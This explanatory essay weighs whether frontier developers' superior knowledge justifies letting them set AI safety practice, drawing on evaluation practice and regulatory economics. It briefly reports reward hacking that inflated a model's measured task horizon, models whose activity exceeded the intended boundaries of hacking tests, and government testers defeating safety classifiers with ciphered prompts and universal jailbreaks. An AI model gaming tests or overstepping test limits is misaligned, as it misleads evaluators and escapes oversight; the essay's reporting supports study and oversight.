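# Developers' information advantage as an argument for letting them define AI safety practice

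## What developers know that outsiders do not

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. These companies, usually called frontier developers, also mostly decide how to keep their models safe. They choose the tests, set the scores that should cause alarm, and pick the protective measures. A few governments have begun to turn parts of this developer-defined practice into law, but most of it remains voluntary. One argument for letting developers define safety practice is based on information asymmetry, meaning that they know relevant things that others do not. Developers have the models, data, computers and working experience, and regulators and independent researchers mostly do not. According to this argument, only developers can therefore tell which tests and protections are meaningful. The strength of the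 argument depends on what exactly developers know and why nobody else knows it.

Most safety work on these models begins with an evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or how well its protections hold. To test whether a model could help with cyberattacks, a tester can enter it in a capture-the-flag exercise, a computer security training game in which players get past defences to find hidden information, and count the rounds it wins. That count is a poor measure of skill without elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability through prompting, tools or further training. A model trained to refuse hacking requests may win no rounds because it refuses, which leaves its skill unknown. To measure the skill, a tester will ask for a version that does not refuse, give it the software a human player would use, and run the exercise again. Refusal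 training is a safeguard, a measure that limits harm from a model, as is a filter that scans users' requests and blocks those asking for working malware.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) summarises one version of OpenAI's framework. A model counts as "High" if it could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and OpenAI must then put safeguards and security controls around it. A model counts as "Critical" if it could open unprecedented new pathways to severe harm, and OpenAI then commits to halting further development until its protections meet a stricter standard.

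### From training run to release

To train a model, a developer's staff gather a huge number of examples from across the internet, remove duplicates, filter out some harmful or private material, and put the rest into a form the model can learn from. The developer knows what went in and what it removed, while outsiders usually learn little about either. This matters for safety because researchers have shown that filtering the data can stop a model from acquiring knowledge about biological threats. Anyone who cannot see the filter therefore lacks a good clue to what the model might know.

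In pre-training, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips run for weeks or months to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. During the run, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, and can test each one to see when an ability appeared. Outsiders see none of this and may not know that a run is under way. Even the existence of a run is sensitive. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists early news of a training run among the things that a disclosure about computing power might give away to competitors.

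In post-training, the developer makes the raw model usable by training it to follow instructions, work through problems and refuse some requests. The developer alternates between training and testing until the results meet its specifications, and ends up with a record of what went wrong and which fixes worked. That record would be among the most useful things for a safety assessor to read, but the company keeps much of it private.

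Developers use many of their models inside the company before releasing them, and some are never released. This is called internal deployment. Charnock and colleagues collect companies' voluntary disclosures about it. Anthropic reported that its staff used the Mythos model widely during the later stages of its development, with a mean fourfold productivity gain among staff who used the preview version. OpenAI reported that its researchers used Codex, its coding agent, to monitor and debug the training of Codex releases. Where companies disclose less, outsiders have to infer. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025, revised 2026) says only that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and GPT-5.5 "appear" to have gone through an internal deployment phase. The interval before release can last months. OpenAI reported six months of safety research, risk assessment and iteration on GPT-4, a precedent cited in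 *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), regulators cannot independently find out which internal systems exist, what they can do or how the company uses them.

Developers' own knowledge may be incomplete here too. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer from the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, raises the possibility that companies assess internal systems less thoroughly than released ones, and so learn of a flaw only when something fails. This is an outside organisation's conjecture, since companies had published too little for anyone to check it.

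Some developers let outside testers examine a model shortly before release. These testers may come from an AI safety or security institute, a government body that tests advanced models, such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), or from private evaluators such as Apollo Research and METR. They often get only black-box access, which lets them query the model and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds further permissions and information, and white-box access lets testers inspect the weights and internals. Testers also have little time. Apollo and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access to its internal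 systems and staff, sees much more. David Rein of METR worked in a similar way when he spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems, and he found several new vulnerabilities.

At release, the developer publishes a system card or model card, a document with test results, some training details and known limitations. The public can then use the model, but through a finished product with filters, and the company may have a stronger model that it has not released. One participant in the interview study expected companies to train a large model, keep it private, and sell cheaper models distilled from it, meaning trained on its outputs. After release, the developer also collects usage data and user feedback, while outsiders hear about the failures that become public.

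### An international account of the gap

In the second edition of the International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026, Bengio and colleagues write that developers know what data they used, what safety problems arose during development and how their models performed on internal evaluations, and that much of this remains undisclosed. More than 100 experts worked on the report, which makes no policy recommendations. It lists such information asymmetries among four kinds of difficulty for policymakers, along with gaps in scientific understanding, market failures, and problems of institutional design and coordination. Bengio and colleagues accept that companies may have legitimate reasons not to disclose information about their data, such as intellectual property, competition and security, but add that nondisclosure can also conceal the use of copyrighted or unlicensed material.

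Policymakers therefore have limited knowledge of how developers test for emerging risks and whether the safeguards work. This contributes to what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early on thin evidence may write useless or harmful rules, but waiting for better evidence may leave people exposed. Bengio and colleagues think the problem has eased somewhat since January 2025, because researchers can study more capable open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and several jurisdictions have introduced transparency and incident-reporting rules. Those rules are too new for anyone to judge their usefulness.

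Gaps in scientific understanding matter to the argument from knowledge as much as gaps in outsiders' information, because developers share them. Developers cannot always predict which behaviours a new training run will produce, and they cannot give robust, quantified assurances that a system will avoid a given harm. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026) highlighted the admission that a model's capabilities and behaviour are often hard to predict "even for developers". Because the Report synthesises published research, it is good evidence that outsiders lack information, but weaker evidence of how much valuable information companies' unpublished files contain.

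### Four kinds of asymmetry

What outsiders lack comes in four kinds, and each would take a different change to supply.

**Facts** are things a company could write down and send, such as the contents of the training data, the results of internal tests, and incidents. Outsiders get them only if the developer chooses to disclose them or a law requires it. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) list such facts in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, and since several of them worked at Google DeepMind, the list is more than a guess at what exists. It includes the architecture and reward functions of current and upcoming training runs, as well as "near misses", which are harms that did not materialise. *Responsible Reporting* proposes sharing commercially sensitive details of development only with government. In the paper on internal deployment, Charnock and colleagues add how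 long models run without human steering and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. They think that publishing summaries, and giving the details only to regulators and trusted third parties, would meet most commercial worries. They concede that no such arrangement protects a company from a regulator who finds its practices alarming, which may be the harder obstacle.

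Recipients of disclosed facts must take them on trust and must know what to ask for. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* describes a circular problem in which a regulator needs information about a company's training compute, capabilities and uses to establish jurisdiction over it, but cannot demand that information until it has established jurisdiction.

Access to weights, checkpoints and logs gives outsiders more than facts alone would, because they can use it to produce findings that the developer never looked for or would rather not report. The developer must grant this access, and both sides must arrange security. In the paper on evaluators, Charnock and colleagues point out that a leak could show adversaries the weak points of a safety filter, and that even the probabilities a model assigns to its possible next words can reveal its size and architecture. They borrow remedies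 from other industries, including temporary accounts and on-site reading rooms, and they favour interfaces that allow inspection without handing over the weights. Some of the material is also a trade secret, which the law protects because it is commercially valuable and its owner keeps it secret, so access may come with a non-disclosure agreement.

**Capacity** means computing power, staff and money. Developing a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the cost has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020, a rate that would take the largest training runs past $1 billion by 2027. A university could not repeat such a run even if the developer disclosed everything about it. Testing a finished model costs far less than building one, but the more demanding tests of AI agents still need substantial computing infrastructure and careful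 methods. Outsiders can get this capacity only if a government funds it or a developer lends them its machines. Developers can run short too, because supervising outside evaluators takes staff time away from other work.

**Tacit knowledge** is know-how gained by doing the work, and it is hard to write down and hand over. An engineer who has watched many training runs may correctly suspect that a sudden jump in a test score comes from leaked questions, without being able to state a rule that a newcomer could apply. Outsiders cannot get this knowledge from documents or system access. An institute has to hire people from the companies, or evaluators have to work alongside company staff for long enough to pick it up. Charnock and colleagues report an objection to deeper access, which is that evaluators who review several companies could inadvertently carry tacit knowledge from one to another.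 No measurement supports this concern, but it is a hint that evaluators do pick up such knowledge, since the objection would make no sense if they could not.

Outsiders lack facts and access because someone withholds them, for good reasons or bad, and that party could stop. A claim that outsiders *cannot* know what developers know therefore has to rest on capacity and tacit knowledge. Outsiders can acquire these with years and money, so the claim becomes one about how quickly they can learn.

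### Knowing, choosing and judging

Arguments about developer-defined practice often treat three questions as one: who knows most about a model, who should choose the tests, and who should judge the results. In the capture-the-flag example, the developer plainly knows most about the model. It does not follow that the developer should choose capture-the-flag as the test, and even less that it should judge whether a model that wins 40 rounds in 100 is safe enough to release.

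Developers' knowledge of their models is a reason to let them choose the tests only if it also makes them good at designing tests. Often it does, since familiarity with a model helps in drawing out what it can do, but outsiders bring their own methods. Charnock and colleagues recount that Anthropic and OpenAI gave UK AISI and CAISI non-public versions of their classifiers, the filters that detect harmful requests and outputs. The government testers found ways around them that the companies had missed despite knowing their own filters best. These included requests in cipher and universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat the safeguards across many kinds of request. The companies used the findings to strengthen their defences. The accounts come from the companies, which had reason to report successes, so they show that outside testers can add something, but not how often they do.

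Deciding whether a risk is acceptable takes more than knowledge of the system, because the answer depends partly on who bears the risk. Many of the possible harms fall on third parties, as Bengio and colleagues observe, while the cost of delay falls on the company. In practice, the company often makes the decision itself, and Bengio and colleagues find no established mechanism for validating it before release.

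Kolt and colleagues name four things a government body needs to receive safety information and act on it: the ability to keep the information secure, the technical competence to understand it, the resources and legal authority to respond, and independence. Only competence is a matter of expertise. A developer has more of it than any government, but cannot be independent when judging its own models. Governments have fallen short on competence. Early drafts of the EU's AI Act did not address foundation models, the general-purpose models on which today's AI products rest, and Kolt and colleagues cite this as a case of regulators being caught off guard. They expect governments to need significant time and talent to build all four capacities.

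## The case for letting developers define safety practice

Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, made the argument bluntly on NBC's *Meet the Press* in May 2023. Asked whether AI needed guardrails, he said he "would much rather have the current companies define reasonable boundaries". Al-Sibai's *Ex-Google CEO Says We Should Trust AI Industry to Self-Regulate* quotes both this remark and his reason, that nobody outside the industry could understand what was possible and there was "no one in the government who could get it right". In the same interview, according to Hetzner's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt tells government to leave A.I. regulation*, he also worried that premature regulation, especially by government, is always "written in a restrictive way". He preferred an agreement among the leading companies to avoid a race to the bottom.

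Most of this concerns what companies know, but the proposed agreement concerns their motives. If knowledge alone made companies careful, they would not need to promise one another not to cut corners. Schmidt objected to officials writing the rules, not to government involvement in general. A federal commission he chaired had recommended in 2021 that the United States put $40 billion into developing AI. He made his objection before any government had an AI safety institute.

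The general argument predates the AI industry. Ogus's encyclopedia entry *Self-Regulation* (1997) is about a legislature that has decided to regulate a trade or profession and must choose who will write the rules. A body of practitioners usually knows more than the legislature about the trade and possible innovations in it, so it spends less on working out the rules. Its members are more likely to trust it, which makes compliance cheaper to monitor. Its procedures are less formal, so it can revise rules faster and more cheaply. The trade normally pays for the body, whereas taxpayers usually pay for a public agency. These savings matter most where nobody can define good behaviour precisely, as in advertising. The same is true of AI safety, since nobody can yet write a rule that specifies what makes a powerful model safe enough.

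Ogus has in mind a collective body that restrains its members, but frontier developers have mostly written separate safety frameworks, each for its own models. Ogus sees no need to give a firm's internal standards legal force if suppliers compete, customers have adequate information and the activity harms no one else. AI developers compete, but their customers lack much of the relevant information, and a misused model can hurt people who never bought it.

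### The argument step by step

At its strongest, the argument runs like this:

1. Developers see new models before anyone else.
2. Getting a model to show its full ability takes tools and computing power that developers have and most outsiders lack.
3. The science of testing changes faster than rules can.
4. A wrong rule wastes effort or locks in bad tests.
5. Therefore, developers should define safety practice.

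Steps 1 to 4 are empirical, and evidence could show any of them to be false or exaggerated. Step 5 is a recommendation, and it follows only if one adds that the people who know most should decide. Most of the logical objections concern this step.

Nobody seriously disputes that developers see their models first, but the claim that they have tools and computing power outsiders lack needs more support. The best example is OpenAI's release of gpt-oss, an open-weight model. An attacker with the weights can retrain the model for harmful purposes, so OpenAI's staff did this themselves to see whether the retrained model could reach the "High" level of their framework in areas such as biology or hacking. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that the company asked outside assessors to review the experiment instead of repeating it because the work needed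 infrastructure and expertise "not commonly available outside of major AI labs". Over several weeks OpenAI shared test records and details of the retraining method, and the assessors' comments led it to change the final procedure. The example supports the claim that outsiders could not easily have run the experiment, but it also shows that they understood it well enough to improve it.

Even a test that outsiders can run may give a misleading result if they set it up badly. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how much depends on the "harness", the software around a model that supplies its tools, keeps track of its work and lets it retry after a mistake. GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking exercises when the harness preserved the important parts of earlier work as the record grew, so a tester who left that feature out would have underestimated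 the model. Results also depend on the token budget, which limits how many small chunks of text a model can process. When UK AISI raised the budget in one of its hacking tests from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget.

But a government institute ran that last test, so it does not prove that only developers can do such work. Developers can evidently share some of what they know, too. OpenAI says it gives outside evaluators specific guidance on elicitation and asks them to run at least a baseline test through Codex, its coding agent.

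Testing methods change quickly. Many earlier evaluations judged a model's answers to questions, which is a poor way to assess a system that can use tools and work through a task in many steps. Newer methods have their own problems. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task would take a human. The first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, meaning that the model had exploited shortcuts in the test, and removing those successes cut the estimate to about 6 hours. A regulation covering models with time horizons of ten hours or more would have applied to GPT-5.4 under the first estimate but not the second.

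Regulatory theory supports the worry about wrong rules. Ogus (2001), in *Regulatory Institutions and Structures*, distinguishes a performance standard, which sets a result and lets firms choose how to reach it, from a specification standard, which dictates the method. Specification standards go out of date quickly and discourage firms from finding cheaper or better methods. Ogus thinks the case for them is weak unless the rule-maker knows more about the technology than the firms do, or the firms are so alike that there is little innovation to lose. Neither condition is likely to hold for frontier AI. A law requiring a particular evaluation harness or set of questions would probably be a bad law within a year or two. That is a good reason to let developers choose their methods, but not to let them choose the result those methods must achieve.

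### Companies first, law later

Anthropic has defended a milder version, in which companies work out safety practices and the law later adopts what works. *The case for targeted regulation*, published in October 2024, drew on a year of experience with the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy has an "if-then" form, requiring stronger safeguards if a model reaches a defined level of capability. Anthropic said that having to apply the policy made its staff describe threats specifically and pushed several teams to hire. It presented such policies as a prototype for regulation, not a substitute for it.

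Anthropic wanted a limited law that would require developers to publish their policies and the results of their risk evaluations, with some way of checking that the statements were true. Regulators would also encourage good policies, perhaps by naming the threats a policy must address and leaving the details to companies. Anthropic wanted the rules to stay flexible because the science of evaluation was "nascent". It conceded that the public and lawmakers had no way to verify that a company was following its policy, and that a company could satisfy a pure transparency rule by publishing a very weak policy.

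This version avoids the largest gap in Schmidt's argument because it gives developers a head start but not permanent authority. Its weakness is that nobody is required to end the head start. Anthropic urged governments to act within eighteen months, a period that ended in April 2026. In September, according to The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026), Congress had still not enacted a federal framework, though several states had passed their own laws. In a 2025 version of its policy, Anthropic still hoped the policy would serve as a prototype for other companies, but in the meantime a company can rewrite its own policy whenever it likes.

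Companies that write the first safety frameworks also influence later legislation. If legislators start from those frameworks, they inherit the companies' choices about which dangers to test for and where to set the thresholds. Those choices may be good, but legislators will find it harder to notice a danger that every framework omits.

Some people inside the industry doubted from the start that self-regulation would be enough. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), whose contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, called it an important first step but unlikely to provide enough protection. Not all contributors necessarily endorsed every claim. The paper proposed that companies, government and others write standards together, through a process fast enough to keep up with the technology, on the grounds that ordinary rules change too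 slowly.

Documents on outside testing show how the companies-first approach works in practice. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, describes a two-stage process in which a company's own teams assess what a model can do and then whether the safeguards are adequate. Outsiders can support either stage "where appropriate", and the Forum grants that they may add independence as well as expertise. OpenAI hopes that the recommendations in its 2026 playbook will inform national and international rules for evaluation. Its *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes the company's testing with CAISI and UK AISI as a foundation for practices that others can standardise.

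OpenAI has since moved further from Schmidt's position. Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, writes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" and that the United States needs mandatory national regulation instead. He announced support for four California AI bills, including some that OpenAI had not previously endorsed, and attributed the change to the recent jump in capabilities. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) had already proposed making CAISI the main federal institution for frontier safety. In *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, OpenAI says that the federal government should lead the testing of the most advanced systems because no state can fully match the expertise, resources and access required. OpenAI thus uses expertise to argue for a federal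 body over the states, whereas Schmidt had cited government's lack of expertise as a reason to leave the matter to companies.

Part of Lehane's plan keeps the companies-first idea. He wants frontier laboratories to start on shared standards at once, with or without government support, beginning by monitoring models for behaviour that violates human intent. These standards would complement mandatory rules, not replace them. OpenAI is also drafting its own system for reporting serious incidents, which it hopes will inform federal policy. The Star noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. A company can support binding rules while still hoping to shape what they require. Even so, a leading developer that asks for mandatory regulation has given up the claim that nobody in government could regulate AI well.

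### The security argument

Another argument for keeping safety practice inside companies is that it reduces the risk of theft and leaks. Every additional person or computer system with a model's weights, or with details of an attack that defeats its filters, gives a thief another target. The risk adds up even if each outside evaluator is careful. If, for illustration, each of ten evaluators independently had a 1% chance of causing a leak in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be nearly 10%.

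In its 2025 account of external testing, OpenAI treats the danger of outside access as a reason to set conditions on it. By default, outsiders get models that the company intends to release. They get deeper access only when a test requires it, with strict security measures and a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI reviews their publications before they appear. Another danger is that the model may do something the testers cannot contain. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two outside testing partners had identified incidents in which its models' activity went beyond the intended boundaries of hacking tests. It blamed the test set-ups and controls in combination with the models' growing abilities.

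The security argument is a good argument for having few evaluators and protecting them well, but a weak one for having none, because a company's own employees can also leak or steal. In its 2024 post, Anthropic said that its policy's security measures were meant to stop insiders as well as outsiders. Companies manage the risk from employees by limiting what they can access, and they can do the same with evaluators. An embedded evaluator, for instance, never needs to take the weights off the company's machines.

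A regulator also doesn't need a model's weights to decide what a test must establish. It could require evidence that the model's safeguards withstand skilled attackers who have a stated amount of time and money, let the developer run the test, and send one cleared expert to watch. Security requirements would limit who could handle the model, but the regulator could still decide what counted as a pass.

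### Does knowing more give a right to decide?

In *Public and Private Rule Making in Securities Markets*, Mahoney (2003) proposed that the US Securities and Exchange Commission hand much of its rule-writing to stock exchanges, but he found the usual appeal to industry expertise "not terribly persuasive". He argued that expertise helps only if the rule-maker has an incentive to use it for the people the rules protect, and that a regulator with the right incentives can hire experts. He favoured exchanges because they earn more when investors are eager to trade, and so gain from rules that investors value. He would still have kept the Commission to enforce the rules.

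For AI, a defender would need to show that developers gain from safety in a similar way. To some extent they do, since customers avoid products they distrust and one company's accident can damage the whole industry. But someone who buys a coding assistant does not pay less if the same model might help a stranger attack a hospital. The company therefore has a weaker commercial reason to protect the stranger than to protect its customers.

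A defender can reply that Mahoney makes hiring sound too easy, because experts who join a government lose touch with the newest models, and people inside a company will usually notice a new problem first. This is a fair point and a strong reason to consult developers early and often, but it does not settle who should have the final say. Recommendation 94-1 of the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) describes a way to separate consultation from final authority, called audited self-regulation. An industry body with detailed knowledge of its field writes and enforces rules that supplement the law, while a government agency reviews its work and keeps independent powers.

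Grajzl and Murrell (2007) put the trade-off in economic terms, setting the gains from producers' superior knowledge against the losses from their self-interest. A wider knowledge gap makes the developer's advice more valuable, but it also makes outsiders less able to tell when that advice serves the developer. The gap can therefore be as much a reason to check up on developers as to let them decide.

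Self-interest can also make rules too strict. Ogus describes professional bodies that set standards higher than customers needed, which kept competitors out and prices up. Frontier developers could do the same with tests that only the richest companies can afford. Ogus also quotes the objection that with self-regulation, "regulatory capture is there from the outset", since the industry already runs the regulator. The objection is stronger when the rules affect third parties, or when one group writes the rules, interprets them, judges breaches and imposes penalties. A developer that chooses its own threshold, runs the test and decides whether to release the model does most of these things.

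The claim about wrong rules is incomplete because it covers only the mistakes that governments make. Developers can also choose a bad test, and competitors may copy it. The defender's best answer is that a company can drop a bad test in a week, while a legislature may take years to repeal one. That is true if the company notices the mistake and wants to correct it, but a company may have little reason to look for the error when the test makes its model look safe.

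Regulatory theory also treats possible catastrophes differently from ordinary risks. Licensing every product in advance is slow and expensive, and Ogus thinks it needs large benefits to justify it. He suggests that those benefits may exist for nuclear accidents, which are so harmful that prevention is better than punishment afterwards. Anthropic and OpenAI describe some of the risks from their own models in similarly grave terms. To the extent that they are right, the theory that supports leaving ordinary technical methods to practitioners also supports having someone else approve the most dangerous models before release.

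## The case that unequal knowledge calls for oversight

Developers' greater knowledge can also support the case for outside oversight. A frontier developer knows more about its model than other people do and earns more if they think the model is safe, and this combination gives outsiders a reason to check its claims. That reason holds even if nobody at the company lies, because a manager who would lose a product launch if a risk turned out to be large may judge it, in good faith, to be small.

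Economists have studied this situation since the early 1980s, usually with models in which one party knows the facts and another has to act on them. What the second party can learn depends largely on whether the first can lie or can only withhold facts.

### What an unverified report can tell a regulator

Economists call a message "cheap talk" if the sender loses nothing by sending it and the receiver cannot check it. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed cheap talk from a well-informed sender to a receiver with somewhat different interests. In their model, the receiver knows which way the sender leans and allows for it, and the sender in effect reports only a range in which the truth lies. Under some further assumptions, the receiver does better as the two parties' preferences become more alike.

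An invented example shows why the report becomes so vague. Suppose a model's risk is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The regulator chooses how strictly to treat the model, from 0 (no conditions) to 1 (no release), and wants strictness to equal the risk. The developer knows the risk exactly and wants strictness to be 0.1 below it. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the strictness it gets and the strictness it wants.

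If the regulator believed exact figures, a developer with a risk of 0.6 would report 0.5 and get what it wanted. The regulator would learn to add 0.1 to every report, developers would learn to subtract another 0.1, and the figures would soon be useless. Reports can still be informative if the developer says only whether the risk is above or below some cutoff, *c*. The regulator then chooses the middle of the reported range, which is *c*/2 for "low" and (1 + *c*)/2 for "high".

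For reports to be honest, a developer whose risk is exactly at the cutoff *c* must have no preference between the two messages. It wants a strictness of *c* − 0.1, so that figure must equal the midpoint of the regulator's two responses, (1 + 2*c*)/4, which gives *c* = 0.7. The regulator can therefore learn at most whether the risk is above or below 0.7, and it sets strictness at 0.85 or 0.35 accordingly. A cutoff of 0.5 would fail because a developer with a risk of 0.55 would get a response closer to what it wants by calling the risk low.

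Dean (2017) derives the general formula in the lecture notes *Cheap Talk*. If the developer wants strictness to be lower than the regulator does by an amount *a*, the cutoff is 1/2 + 2*a*. Three ranges would be possible only if *a* were below about 0.083. The cutoff reaches 1 when *a* is 0.25, so at that gap or any larger one the developer tells the regulator nothing. Dean adds that even a useful report is never guaranteed, because there is always another stable outcome in which the sender talks at random and the receiver ignores it.

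The table compares the regulator's average loss under several arrangements, for gaps in wishes of 0.1 and 0.4. A verified test here is one whose result the developer cannot alter and the regulator reads correctly.

| Arrangement | Gap of 0.1 | Gap of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator treats every model alike | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Developer sends an unverified report | 0.031 | 0.083 |
| Developer chooses the strictness | 0.009 | 0.117 |
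| Developer chooses, above a legal minimum equal to the gap | 0.009 | 0.075 |
| Verified test sorts models into two equal bands | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| Verified test sorts models into four equal bands | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Verified test gives the exact risk | 0 | 0 |

The first column supports letting developers define safety practice when their wishes are close to the regulator's. In that case, letting the developer choose works much better than asking it for a report, because its choice uses everything it knows and is never off by more than 0.1. This advantage disappears as the gap between their wishes grows. Once the gap passes about a third of the scale, the regulator would do better to ignore the developer and treat every model alike. A verified test is equally valuable whatever the size of the gap, which a real regulator would not know. The example also favors the developer by assuming that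 it knows the risk exactly.

### When silence has an excuse

A developer may be able to withhold a test record but not forge one, perhaps because an outside evaluator signed it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most of the theory into cheap talk, in which people can lie, and "verifiable disclosure", in which they can withhold information but not lie. In separate 1981 papers, Grossman and Milgrom showed that verifiable disclosure can lead people to reveal even bad news, a result economists call unravelling.

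Suppose that five developers have models with risks of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and that each wants to be regulated as lightly as possible. Each can publish proof of its risk or say nothing. If all of them say nothing, the regulator treats every model as average, at 0.5, so the developers at 0.1 and 0.3 do better by publishing. The remaining three now average 0.7, so the developer at 0.5 publishes too. That raises the average to 0.8, and the developer at 0.7 publishes. The regulator can then infer from the last developer's silence that its risk is 0.9. If markets and regulators always worked this way, no law would need to require disclosure.

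Unravelling stops when silence has an innocent explanation. In a modified example, each developer has an even chance of holding no proof, whatever its risk, because nobody has devised a good test for its model. The regulator can then no longer treat silence as an admission of high risk. Developers with risks of 0.7 and 0.9 withhold any proof they have, because the regulator assigns every silent developer the average risk of the silent group, about 0.59. Developers still disclose good results, but the regulator cannot tell withheld bad results from missing ones.

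Frontier developers can give several reasons for withholding test results: the science of testing is immature, some results would help attackers, and others would reveal trade secrets. Any of these may be true in a given case, so a dishonest developer can plausibly give them too. The regulator therefore needs someone with the authority to find out whether a result exists and whether the reason for withholding it is real. It also needs the power to treat unexplained silence harshly, because a developer loses nothing by staying silent if the regulator cannot act.

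### Making honesty pay

A regulator can also write its rules so that the company gains nothing by misreporting. In *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs*, Baron and Myerson (1982) considered a monopoly that knows its production costs and a regulator that does not. If the regulator sets a price to cover whatever costs the firm reports, the firm will exaggerate them. Baron and Myerson worked out the best schedule of prices and payments for the regulator to commit to in advance. Under this schedule, a firm does best by reporting its costs truthfully, but an efficient firm keeps some extra profit.

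In a simplified, invented case, a government wants to buy safety tests from a developer that can run them for either $2 million or $4 million each, and only the developer knows which. The government could offer $20 million for five tests, which just covers a high-cost developer's expenses, but a low-cost developer could take the same contract and make $10 million. To persuade a low-cost developer to accept a contract for ten tests instead, the government must pay $30 million for work that costs $20 million. If the government cuts the smaller contract to three tests for $12 million, a low-cost developer could make only $6 million from it, so the government needs to pay only $26 million for the ten tests. The government thus buys fewer tests than it would like from a high-cost developer in order to pay less to a low-cost one.

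Governments rarely buy safety tests this way. More often, a developer says that a safeguard would be ruinously expensive and hopes for a weaker requirement, but the incentive to exaggerate is the same. In the example, the developer's choice of contract reveals whether its costs are high or low, so the government does not have to audit them. It only has to confirm that the developer ran the agreed number of tests.

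### Rules that use what the company knows

The two kinds of standard that Ogus distinguished both suit frontier AI badly, because a performance standard needs a measurable result and a specification standard needs a regulator who knows the right method. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) describes an alternative in which the law requires a firm to study its own hazards, plan how to control them and keep records, while the regulator checks the planning and whether the firm follows the plan. In food safety, for instance, a processor must identify where contamination could enter, set limits such as a cooking temperature, and record whether it met them.

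Coglianese and Lazer concluded that management-based regulation can work well where firms differ from one another and their results are hard to monitor. Frontier AI clearly meets the second condition, since nobody can directly measure the chance that a model will help with a serious attack. It meets the first less clearly, since the few companies involved build similar products. A safety framework already resembles the plan that such regulation requires. The regulation would add a legal duty to have one, an outsider to review it and a penalty for ignoring it. The weak point, as Coglianese and Lazer recognised, is that people disagree about what good management is, so a company could complete every part of its plan and still test for the wrong dangers.

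Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson (2004), in *Seeking Truth for Power*, treated information gathering as a strategic problem, because firms hold much of what an agency needs to know and can foresee how it will use what they disclose. An agency can exploit differences between companies' interests. A developer that has built a strong filter gains if the agency learns that such filters are practical, while a competitor without one would rather claim they are impossible. Asking several developers the same question also makes an unusual answer easier to spot. These advantages shrink if the companies first agree on a common position through an industry body.

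The most demanding of these approaches is supervision, which Wills defends in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI. Supervisors have both the power to gather information and wide discretion over how to use it, as some bank examiners and nuclear inspectors do. Wills thinks governments should use supervision only where no other kind of regulation can achieve the objective, the objective matters more than the danger of giving officials so much discretion, and supervision could succeed. He argues that supervising frontier developers meets this test because no other approach can both allow innovation and avoid the risks.

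Disclosure theory helps explain the appeal of officials who may ask a developer any question at any time. A company can prepare for a fixed annual report, but it cannot easily prepare for such questioning. The officials can also find out whether an excuse for silence is genuine. Assigning a team to each frontier developer is affordable because there are so few.

The same discretion is risky because supervisors who talk to a company's staff every day may start to see its problems as the company does, or hope to work there. Wills's claim that nothing else would work is also hard to establish, because governments have barely tried the alternatives in this industry.

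### A trial before full release

All the approaches so far assume that the company knows something the regulator needs. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, instead models a case in which nobody knows how much harm a new AI system will do, and the developer is more optimistic about it than the rest of society. In the model, the developer and the regulator honestly disagree, and the regulator cannot see exactly what the developer believes.

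A developer in this position releases too much. Suppose a system is worth $20 to each user, and each additional user causes $50 of expected harm to the public, of which the developer bears $1. The developer gains by releasing a system that society would be better off without. Making the developer pay for all the harm would solve the problem if it shared society's beliefs about the harm. But if it expects only $10 of harm per user, it will still release the system because it expects to gain.

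The regulator could instead charge in advance for expected harm and adjust the charge to each developer's beliefs. Guerreiro and colleagues show that this would work if the regulator could observe those beliefs. If it has to ask developers what they believe, they will pretend to be more worried than they are, because the adjustment makes optimists pay more.

Under their solution, the regulator allows full release at once if uncertainty about the harm is low. If it is high, the regulator permits a beta test with a limited number of users. Both sides see the results, and the regulator then approves wider release or orders the developer to withdraw the system. The size of the test balances the value of the information against the harm done while gathering it. A developer left to itself would choose a larger test than the regulator, because it bears little of the harm and expects less of it.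 The regulator never needs to know what the developer believes. In the model, this produces the best possible outcome for society, even when a company cannot pay for all the damage it causes.

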